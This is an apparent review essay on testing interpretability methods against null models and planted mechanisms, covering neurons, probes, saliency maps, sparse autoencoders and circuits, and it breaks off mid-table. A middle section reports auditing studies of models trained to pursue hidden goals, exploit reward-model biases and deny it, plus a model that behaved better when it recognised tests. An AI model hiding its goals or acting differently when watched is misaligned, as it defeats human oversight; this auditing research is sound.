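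Tigges and colleagues also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This check is useful but easy to pass. The description "cat faces or car fronts" would also distinguish the images that activate the InceptionV1 neuron from random pictures, so a high score can't show that a description has found one meaning rather than two. In a harder test, a model wrote new text from the description, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

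Earlier in the year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported a compatible result, that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the companion paper's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. The number needed rose, and the largest model used about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if each neuron becomes easier to describe in a larger model, a full account of one prediction has many more neurons to cover.

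Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the Gospel of John and text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This neuron looks polysemantic if a researcher describes the inputs that activate it, but simple if they describe its effect on the output.

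Even if a network's MLP neurons have no superposition, other parts of the network may. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition would cause too much interference among these neurons, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. If so, researchers would still need to decompose the residual stream.

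### A test for the pointed-shape account

The two accounts of the InceptionV1 neuron make different predictions for some images and the same predictions for others.

| Image | If it detects pointed shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat face | Fires | Fires |
| V-shaped flame | Fires | Silent |
| Cat or car with its points rounded off | Silent | Fires |
| Snail's shell | Silent | Silent |

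The reported responses to flames and pool tables support the pointed-shape account. The neuron's silence on the dobermann and the snail's shell is much weaker evidence, because a detector of cats and cars wouldn't respond to them either. Edited photographs of cats and cars would be more informative. A researcher could remove the points, check that the network still recognises the animal or vehicle, and see whether the neuron stops firing. Cat legs are another good test, since it isn't obvious that they contain the pointed shape.

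How strongly the neuron fires would matter, as well as whether it fires. If cats produced a strong response and flames with similar contours produced a weak one, the description would have to mention both the shape and cats, and would be much less simple.

To test superposition itself, researchers would have to examine the later layers. If the network had stored "cat" and "car" in the same neuron, later neurons should combine that neuron with others to recover the two separately. Cammarata makes this argument about another famous InceptionV1 example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. He reports that no later neuron combines those neurons in the way that would recover the car feature.

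## How can a real explanation be told from an artefact?

Comparing rival explanations is worthwhile only if the method that produced them responds to what the network does. Some methods return a plausible explanation for almost any system. Researchers can check for this by running the whole analysis, unchanged, on a null model, a system they know lacks the claimed mechanism. If they still get an explanation, getting one from the real network is not evidence that the mechanism exists.

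### Thirty discoveries in noise

The dead salmon in the 2009 brain scan was a null model in this sense. A dead fish can't respond to photographs of people, so if any region of its brain seemed to track the people's emotions, that result had to be an error.

The error came from the number of tests. When there is no real effect, a test with a 5% threshold still gives a positive result one time in 20. Among 600 independent tests of this kind, about 30 will come out positive (600 × 0.05), and the chance of getting none is about one in 23 trillion. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, but it also makes the tests miss more of the weak effects that are real.

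*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether sentiment correlated with the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level, although the network had learned nothing. According to the paper, a correction for multiple tests should remove them.

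A correction is not enough, because a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. A random network still turns "terrible" and "wonderful" into different vectors, so the average over a sentence depends on the words in it, and a probe can learn which averages go with bad reviews. The activations do contain information about sentiment, but it comes from the words, and the probe, not the network, learned to use it.

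### Comparing with random networks

The paper therefore proposes using random networks, rather than random guessing, as the standard of comparison.

1. Run the analysis on the trained network and record a score T, such as the probe's accuracy.
2. Give the network new random weights B times, and repeat the whole analysis each time.
3. Calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score T or higher) / (B + 1).

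If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank in a group made up of itself and B random networks. The smallest possible p is therefore 1/(B + 1), so a researcher needs at least 19 random networks to reach 0.05. If one of the 19 matches or beats the trained network, p rises to 2/20, or 0.1.

Testing several layers takes more random networks. BERT has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, the best layer of the trained network can be compared with the best layer of each random one. That is a single test, so 19 random networks are enough again.

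*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| Property | Model | Comparison with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer was reliably better, though all beat guessing by a wide margin |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers were better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers were clearly better |

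For the places, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent words before the first layer. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but the embeddings already contained much of the information about location.

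The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The paper's claim that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after full randomisation is also too strong, because at a 5% threshold up to one random network in 20 would still pass.

### Choosing the null model

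Random weights are only one option, and each null model tests something different.

| Null model | What it means if the trained network scores higher |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The result depends on training |
| One block of layers re-initialised | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | The result depends on particular units or directions, beyond the distances and angles between activations |
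| Labels shuffled | The analysis found more than it could by fitting noise |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The result depends on the later part of training |

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. The sentiment probe on the random BERT could score higher than a probe trained on shuffled labels, because the activations carry information about the words, but we would not expect it to score higher than probes on other random networks. Rotating the activations is no use for testing an ordinary linear probe, because retraining can rotate the probe's weights to match and give the same score. Rotation could test a claim that one particular unit detects sentiment, because it mixes the units together.

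### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Several years earlier, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran similar checks on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and observed how its saliency maps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

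Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It calculates a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that doesn't use the network.

The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still showed the bird's outline after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers, but the ranking of its pixels by signed value lost its correlation with the original almost as soon as randomisation began. The outline survives because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient, and the digit's shape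 shows up for any network.

The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to classify each. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, as did plain gradients. If a photograph contains only one object, most maps will highlight it, so trained and random networks may produce similar maps more because of the photograph than because of a fault in the method.

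The checks are still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a newer image classifier. The classifier's maps changed a great deal, which shows that they depend on its weights. They could still highlight the wrong pixels, so the paper goes too far in taking the change to suggest that they highlight the parts of the image the model uses.

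### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each word's vector.

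To score a latent, a language model described what activates it, then used the description to judge which marked words in other passages activate it. Only the control scored near chance, and in many settings latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones.

The latents themselves differed. Those from random networks tended to fire on one word or a few, such as one that fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a latent's activation falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained networks but not the random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference, because "fires on the word papers" is an easy description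 to get right.

It's debatable whether the latents from random networks are artefacts at all. Suppose the vectors that enter the network are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz. A random layer that multiplies them by W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the code z is the same. An SAE that recovers z has found real structure in the text, even though the network learned nothing. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility. In their toy experiments, random networks with ReLU units also seemed to make some inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. A random network can therefore serve as a null model for the claim that training produced a latent, but not for the claim that the latent tracks the word "papers", because that claim is also true in the random network.

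Random networks also don't always score well. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model did relatively badly, and Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of one-layer transformers and one of models trained on chess games, in which trained networks did clearly better. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse in the input. For example, a word like "serendipitous" is rare in text, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork may not be rare in games.

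### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained network and made part of the SAE random instead. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When some features were much more common than others, the reconstructions from all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three designs recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them the most common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features when they were equally common, so the other designs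 must have failed there for some other reason.

The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

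The restricted versions scored close to the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on predicting a concept from a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). An editing test might change the country the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

No single restricted version achieved all three scores, however. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B:

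| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Fully trained SAEs outperformed the restricted versions in most of Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, although their paper describes the restricted versions as matching them. Across three layers and two designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. That makes 71 significant results in 90 tests, whereas a 5% threshold would give four or five if there were no real differences.

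The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. If r is the random starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68.

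When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire, and the interpretability and probing scores measure only that. The frozen encoder is therefore a better null model for those two scores. It did noticeably worse, with only about 30% of its latents having an interpretability score above 0.7.

The editing score has a different weakness. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages whether the intended fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, while the fully trained version scored 0.527. Because both scores are near 0.5, their closeness mostly shows that neither SAE edits well.

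To test a possible defence of SAEs, that groups of latents represent concepts together, Korznikov and colleagues let the probe use five latents. The best restricted versions were still only 3% to 8% behind. They present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict on SAEs, and the evidence supports that narrower conclusion. A score of 0.90 means little without a partly random SAE's score for comparison.

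### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used formal tests to check six published circuits for three properties that an ideal circuit should have.

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to get the higher score.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
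- **Minimality:** every edge matters more than a superfluous one. For comparison, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing edges from those.

Two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. The other four circuits had been discovered in models, and none of them passed all three. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing documentation in computer code passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit failed all three, as did a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The discovered circuits still differed greatly from random subnetworks.

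Passing these three tests is weaker evidence than passing the test with random networks, because they assume the circuit is ideal unless the data show a flaw, whereas that test assumes there is nothing to find. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. So does the Bonferroni correction, which Shi and colleagues apply when they test many edges, because it requires stronger evidence to count any one edge as superfluous.

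Failing a test can also be misleading. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scores 0.001 too low fails, while one that scores much too high half the time and much too low the other half passes. In the network with two copies of the input, the circuit with A alone fails the independence test because B still produces the right output. Any backup pathway outside a circuit can cause the same failure, even if the circuit contributes to the behaviour.

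Shi and colleagues also propose a more flexible test of whether a circuit is more faithful than random ones. How hard the test is to pass depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. Mahale's later comparison, for example, used random circuits of matching size. *The Dead Salmons* extends the same approach from circuits to probes and other methods.

### Errors that pass these tests

A null model gives a fair comparison only if the researcher repeats every step on it, including the choice of what to report. Suppose someone tries 20 independent analyses on the trained network, picks the best, and runs only that one on the random networks. Even if training made no difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 would pass at the 5% threshold.

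Two wrong explanations can both pass a fair comparison. For example, the circuit with A alone and the circuit with B alone would both beat circuits from networks that don't do the task.

Even if a probe does better on a trained network than on random networks, the model may not use the information the probe reads. The experiment on place names, for example, did not test whether altering Pythia-160M's activations changed its answers.

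Some errors come from the examples the researcher studied. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates into Spanish, trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the translation masculine. It might detect doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, in which case there is no such bias. On text like the training data, the neuron fires on the same sentences under both accounts, so both would do equally well when compared with a random network. A researcher needs sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, to tell the two accounts apart.

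Lee and colleagues also cite a real case in which an SAE feature for refusing requests, found with chat-formatted text, did not carry over to ordinary web pages. Comparing that feature with any number of random networks on the same chats would not have revealed the problem.

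## Do the methods recover mechanisms that are known in advance?

A method that finds nothing in a random network might also find nothing in a real one. To check, researchers need a network that contains a mechanism they already know, usually because they put it there. They can then run the method and compare the mechanism it finds with the known one.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to plant a mechanism in a network is to write it as a program and translate the program into weights, without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become feedforward blocks, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

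One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network works in two steps:

1. A block of units writes 1 at each position that holds an "x" and 0 everywhere else.
2. An attention head averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one.

The network's internal vectors have 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two each hold the result of one step. The network also has an attention layer and a block that do nothing. A circuit search succeeds if it returns the working block and head and leaves out these idle parts.

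Compiled networks differ from trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own directions, so there is no superposition, and most weights and activations are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A search that only discarded inactive components would do well on a compiled network but badly on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress the internal vectors into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition, but the inactive components remained inactive.

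### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer to follow the compiled program. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or block, then train the transformer to give the same output as the program after matching interchange interventions on both. They are thus training for interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is normally used to test a proposed algorithm.

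A network can match the program on the assigned components while other components also affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x and then adds 2, and the network has three units, A = 3x, B = x and C = −x, with the output A + B + C + 2. Only A belongs to the planted circuit. On the input 1, the output is 5. If we swap in A's value from a run on the input 4, the output becomes 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, the same result as making that swap in the program. But swapping in only B's value from that run gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, so B affects the output too. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalise any change in the output when they swap a component outside the circuit.

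InterpBench is a collection of 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The paper introducing it evaluated circuit searches on 16 of these networks. In validation, each of the 16 matched its program after every activation swap inside its circuit, and no swap outside the circuit changed an output.

Gupta and colleagues scored five search methods by the probability that a random edge from the true circuit ranks above a random edge outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. ACDC did significantly better than plain edge attribution patching (EAP) and two mask-based methods. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the mask-based search over whole components about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits people had found by hand, had not shown which of these two methods was better. ACDC and EAP-IG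 did not differ significantly. The researchers take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but 16 networks are too few to rule out a modest difference.

The training may have influenced the ranking. Plain EAP depends on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because training continued until the swaps gave perfect scores. ACDC tests edges by replacing signals, much as the training did. Plain EAP might therefore do better on an ordinary network than it did here.

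This training also removes the backup pathways that make real models difficult to analyse. If the planted circuit contained only A, the earlier network with two copies of the input would fail the training test, because B would keep the output the same when A was swapped. A good score on InterpBench is therefore not evidence that a method can find backups.

The planted circuits may also be slightly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components outside a circuit with their average values, the output stayed the same, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) sometimes changed it. This could happen if a component outside the circuit always adds 2, because swapping or averaging its values leaves the 2 in place, while zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

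Even a perfect planted circuit can have a rival description. Suppose the planted program computes the fraction of letters that are "x" by marking each "x" and averaging the marks. The network could also be described as marking every letter that is *not* an "x", averaging those marks and subtracting the result from 1. Any swap between runs has the same effect under both descriptions. Even if the difference is harmless, a grader whose answer key says "detects x" could count "detects everything except x" as an error. The training ensures that the planted description passes the interchange tests, but other descriptions may pass them too.

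### Which MIB scores have an answer key

The benchmark MIB, from Mueller and colleagues, uses four tasks and five models, and one of its two tracks compares methods for finding circuits. MIB can check whether a method found the right edges only in its InterpBench model, the only one with a known circuit. The other models, such as GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, were not built to follow a circuit, so MIB scores methods on them by faithfulness. Those scores rank the methods against one another, but Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking.

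MIB's other track tests whether methods can find the variables of an algorithm that researchers have proposed, such as the carried 1 in addition. Here too, no one knows in advance whether the model uses those variables, so the low scores for the carry in Llama and Gemma could mean that the methods missed it or that the models don't compute it. If a network had been trained to carry the 1, we could blame a low score on the method.

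### Saying what each component does

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can explain a circuit's components once they have been found. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, contains 84 circuits from InterpBench, whose 163 components each have one of five role labels and a short description based on the original program.

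An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It has to label and describe each component, then work out the circuit's overall task. The researchers' own agent, HyVE, observes a component's activations, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal with an intervention, for up to three rounds. Two language models mark the descriptions, and the lower mark is used.

The table gives the results for four underlying models. The last column comes from a separate trial on ten components of a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

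| Model | Correct labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task | Llama roles: right / partly right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 / 2 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | Not tested |

The label scores look better than they are, because always answering "mapper", the most common label, would be right 44% of the time. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components each.

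Naming the task is weak evidence of understanding the mechanism, because an agent might guess the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It named the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it answered from the examples without loading the network. However, removing the stage in which HyVE tests its proposals lowered its task accuracy by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model.

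Gemini was best at naming the planted tasks but got seven of the ten Llama components wrong. It often treated a signal that correlated with the answer as a cause of it. The Llama circuit includes backup heads and components that look important but have little effect when altered. This is only one circuit, and its components' roles are less certain than those in the planted circuits because the researchers had to establish them with their own interventions. Even so, the result suggests that success on small planted circuits may not carry over to a trained language model.

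### A mechanism that people had already worked out

The known mechanism can also come from earlier research. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* (2025) uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues found neurons that lower the scores of years before the one in the prompt and raise the scores of later years.

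Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, trains a sparse substitute for the network's blocks of ordinary units and traces how the substitute's latents influence one another and the output. Goodfire's researchers used the 1711 prompt to choose the most influential latents, then tried about 100 other years to see what those latents did.

Some of the results matched the known mechanism. The graph connected the "11" in the prompt to the final position, and several influential latents promoted later years. However, the latent that contributed most to the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the prompt, so it would promote 62 even if the year in the prompt were 1790. Another affected the output only when the year ended in 11. A latent that ranked 14th of 137 promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

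These differences don't establish that circuit tracing failed. The substitute may have divided the mechanism in an unnatural way, or Hanna and colleagues may have missed part of it. We can't assume their published circuit for this task is correct, since a version of it failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests. Goodfire's researchers also suspect that choosing latents from a single prompt included some irrelevant ones. We could tell these possibilities apart only in a network with a planted mechanism.

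### Finding a planted goal

Researchers can also train a language model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then ask investigators to find the goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model the goal of getting high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training. They first trained the model on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to deny having this goal.

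The researchers had to check that they had planted a general goal and not just 47 habits. The model also exploited the five biases they had held out, but this isn't enough to show a general goal, because the documents mentioned those five and the model might do whatever the documents describe. In a better test, the researchers put new biases in the prompt. The model followed them more when the prompt attributed them to reward models than when they had nothing to do with reward models, according to notes on *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. An observer needs this kind of evidence to choose among goals that fit the same behaviour.

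Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, which included the documents about reward models, so the game can't show the effect of access to the network's internals alone.

*AuditBench*, a larger benchmark, shows clearer differences between the tools. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, by combining two training methods with two ways of discouraging confessions. One method used example conversations and the other used documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all the models on evasive answers, and for half of them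 they also penalised confessions.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, so the table shows the effect of adding one more tool.

| Added tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
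| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that someone else began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools with access to its internals helped mainly on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and not penalised for confessing. On these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and also not penalised for confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

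Part of the gap may come from how the researchers used the tools. A helper model wrote varied prompts for the best black-box tools, and the agent could suggest what to look for. The tools that read activations received 50 generic prompts, which might not trigger a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. The agent also sometimes ignored a useful tool, mistook noise for evidence or failed to turn good evidence into a guess. The results therefore measure what this agent could find with these tools, and the activations may contain more information than it found.

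The success rates would also be easier to interpret with a baseline, because ten guesses such as "it flatters users" and "it promotes itself" might match some planted behaviours by luck. Running the agent on the unmodified Llama and comparing its guesses with the same 14 behaviours would measure how often that happens.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than goals that arise during ordinary training. The agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. On models trained on documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time, even when the researchers had penalised the models for confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Minder and colleagues that simple interpretability techniques can reveal what some of these models were trained on. A tool that detects traces of those documents may not work on a goal that no document described.

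### Describing activations in words

Some newer tools answer questions about a model's activations in plain language. One is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations and a written question as input. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play Taboo, in which it must help the user guess a secret word without saying it. From that model's activations, the oracle named both the goal of the game and the word, "tree".

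An oracle can answer correctly without reading the model's reasoning, because activations contain a lot of information about the text the model is processing. The oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this a text-inversion confound. For example, an oracle given an activation from a film review might answer that the model considers the film bad. If the review contains the word "terrible", the oracle could base its answer on that word alone, even if the model has made no judgement about the film.

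The standard training may encourage this shortcut. One of its tasks is to predict the words before or after a sequence of activations, so it directly rewards reconstructing text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes partly fixing the standard training's problems by using better training conversations and activations from several layers and positions. But using more positions could also make the text easier to reconstruct, so an oracle's score might rise even if it learned nothing more about the model's computation.

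To measure the effect of the shortcut, researchers can put the same questions to a language model that sees only the text. If that model does as well as the oracle, the oracle's score is no evidence that it used anything besides the text. A planted secret allows a stricter test. Researchers can run the Taboo model and a copy without the Taboo training on the same opening message, before the conversation contains any clues, and give the oracle the activations from both. If the oracle answers "tree" only for the trained model, the difference can't come from the text.

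AuditBench comes close to this test because its generic prompts don't mention the planted behaviour. Activation oracles were among the best internal tools there, but they beat ordinary chat on only eight of the 14 behaviours. A tool with no effect would win on about seven by chance, so this is weak evidence that the descriptions added anything.

Natural-language autoencoders have a different built-in check. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A close match means the description carried most of the information in the activation. But a description that only repeated the input text could also pass, because anyone with the text and the network can compute the activation exactly. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that the words describe what the network is doing with the text.

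As with a probe, researchers would still have to change the part of the activation that the oracle describes and check whether the model's hints still point to "tree".

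## Does it matter if several explanations survive?

Even a method that does well on planted mechanisms can leave more than one explanation for an ordinary model. Whether that is a problem depends on what people want from an explanation, and researchers disagree about this.

### Realists, pragmatists and pluralists

Realists hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, and that an explanation is right only if it describes that algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism for this reason. Realism is easier to defend for networks than for most things scientists study, because the weights fix every step of the computation. Knowing the real mechanism would also give us a reason to trust predictions about untested situations.

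Cammarata takes a broadly realist view in urging researchers to study a network's own neurons and circuits. He contrasts this with methods that start from a list of hypothesised features and usually ignore the original network. But several algorithms may still fit a network with legible parts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both reached a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, each in several places in the network. A realist can reply that perfect IIA isn't enough to show that a network carries out an algorithm, but then has to explain what would be enough.

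Pragmatists hold that an explanation is good if people can use it to predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons* takes this view, citing philosophers such as Dewey, van Fraassen and Cartwright. The best argument for it is that incomplete explanations already work. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) cites this case and points out that the researchers understood very little of what happened inside the model.

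Pluralists hold that different purposes call for different descriptions. Méloux and colleagues connect this view to philosophers who think the world is too complex for any single comprehensive explanation. They also suggest that people expect a unique explanation partly because they like definite conclusions and find conflicting accounts unsatisfying.

### Compatible and incompatible explanations

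Accepting several explanations works well when they describe a model at different levels. If a model works out 17 + 25, "the model adds the two numbers" and "the model adds the ones digits and carries the 1" can both be true, and which is more useful depends on the question. But "it carries the 1" and "it looks up the whole sum in a memorised table" are rival claims about the method, so at least one is false unless the model has a separate pathway for each.

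Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. Their definition includes cases where the same algorithm seems to be in two different parts of the network. Some of those conflicts depend on the wording. In the network where units A and B each copy the input, "A carries the signal" and "B carries the signal" are both true. They conflict only if someone adds that one of the units is the only one carrying it.

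If two teams give incompatible answers to the same question, pluralism is no reason to accept both.

### Four rules for the same payments

A made-up case shows how far we can rely on the pragmatic standard. Suppose a bank uses a network to decide which card payments to hold for review, and researchers run 2,000 past payments through it. All 300 payments over £1,000 went to shops abroad, and the other 1,700, which were smaller, went to domestic shops. The network holds the 300 and passes the rest. One hidden unit is active on exactly those 300, and when the researchers set it to zero, the network passes them too.

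One researcher concludes that the unit detects large payments, and another that it detects foreign ones. Both explanations predict all 2,000 decisions, and the bank could use either to switch the holds off. But they make different predictions about a £5,000 payment to a domestic shop. Two other rules fit the sample as well.

| Payment | In the sample? | Large | Foreign | Large and foreign | Large or foreign |
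|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, at home | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
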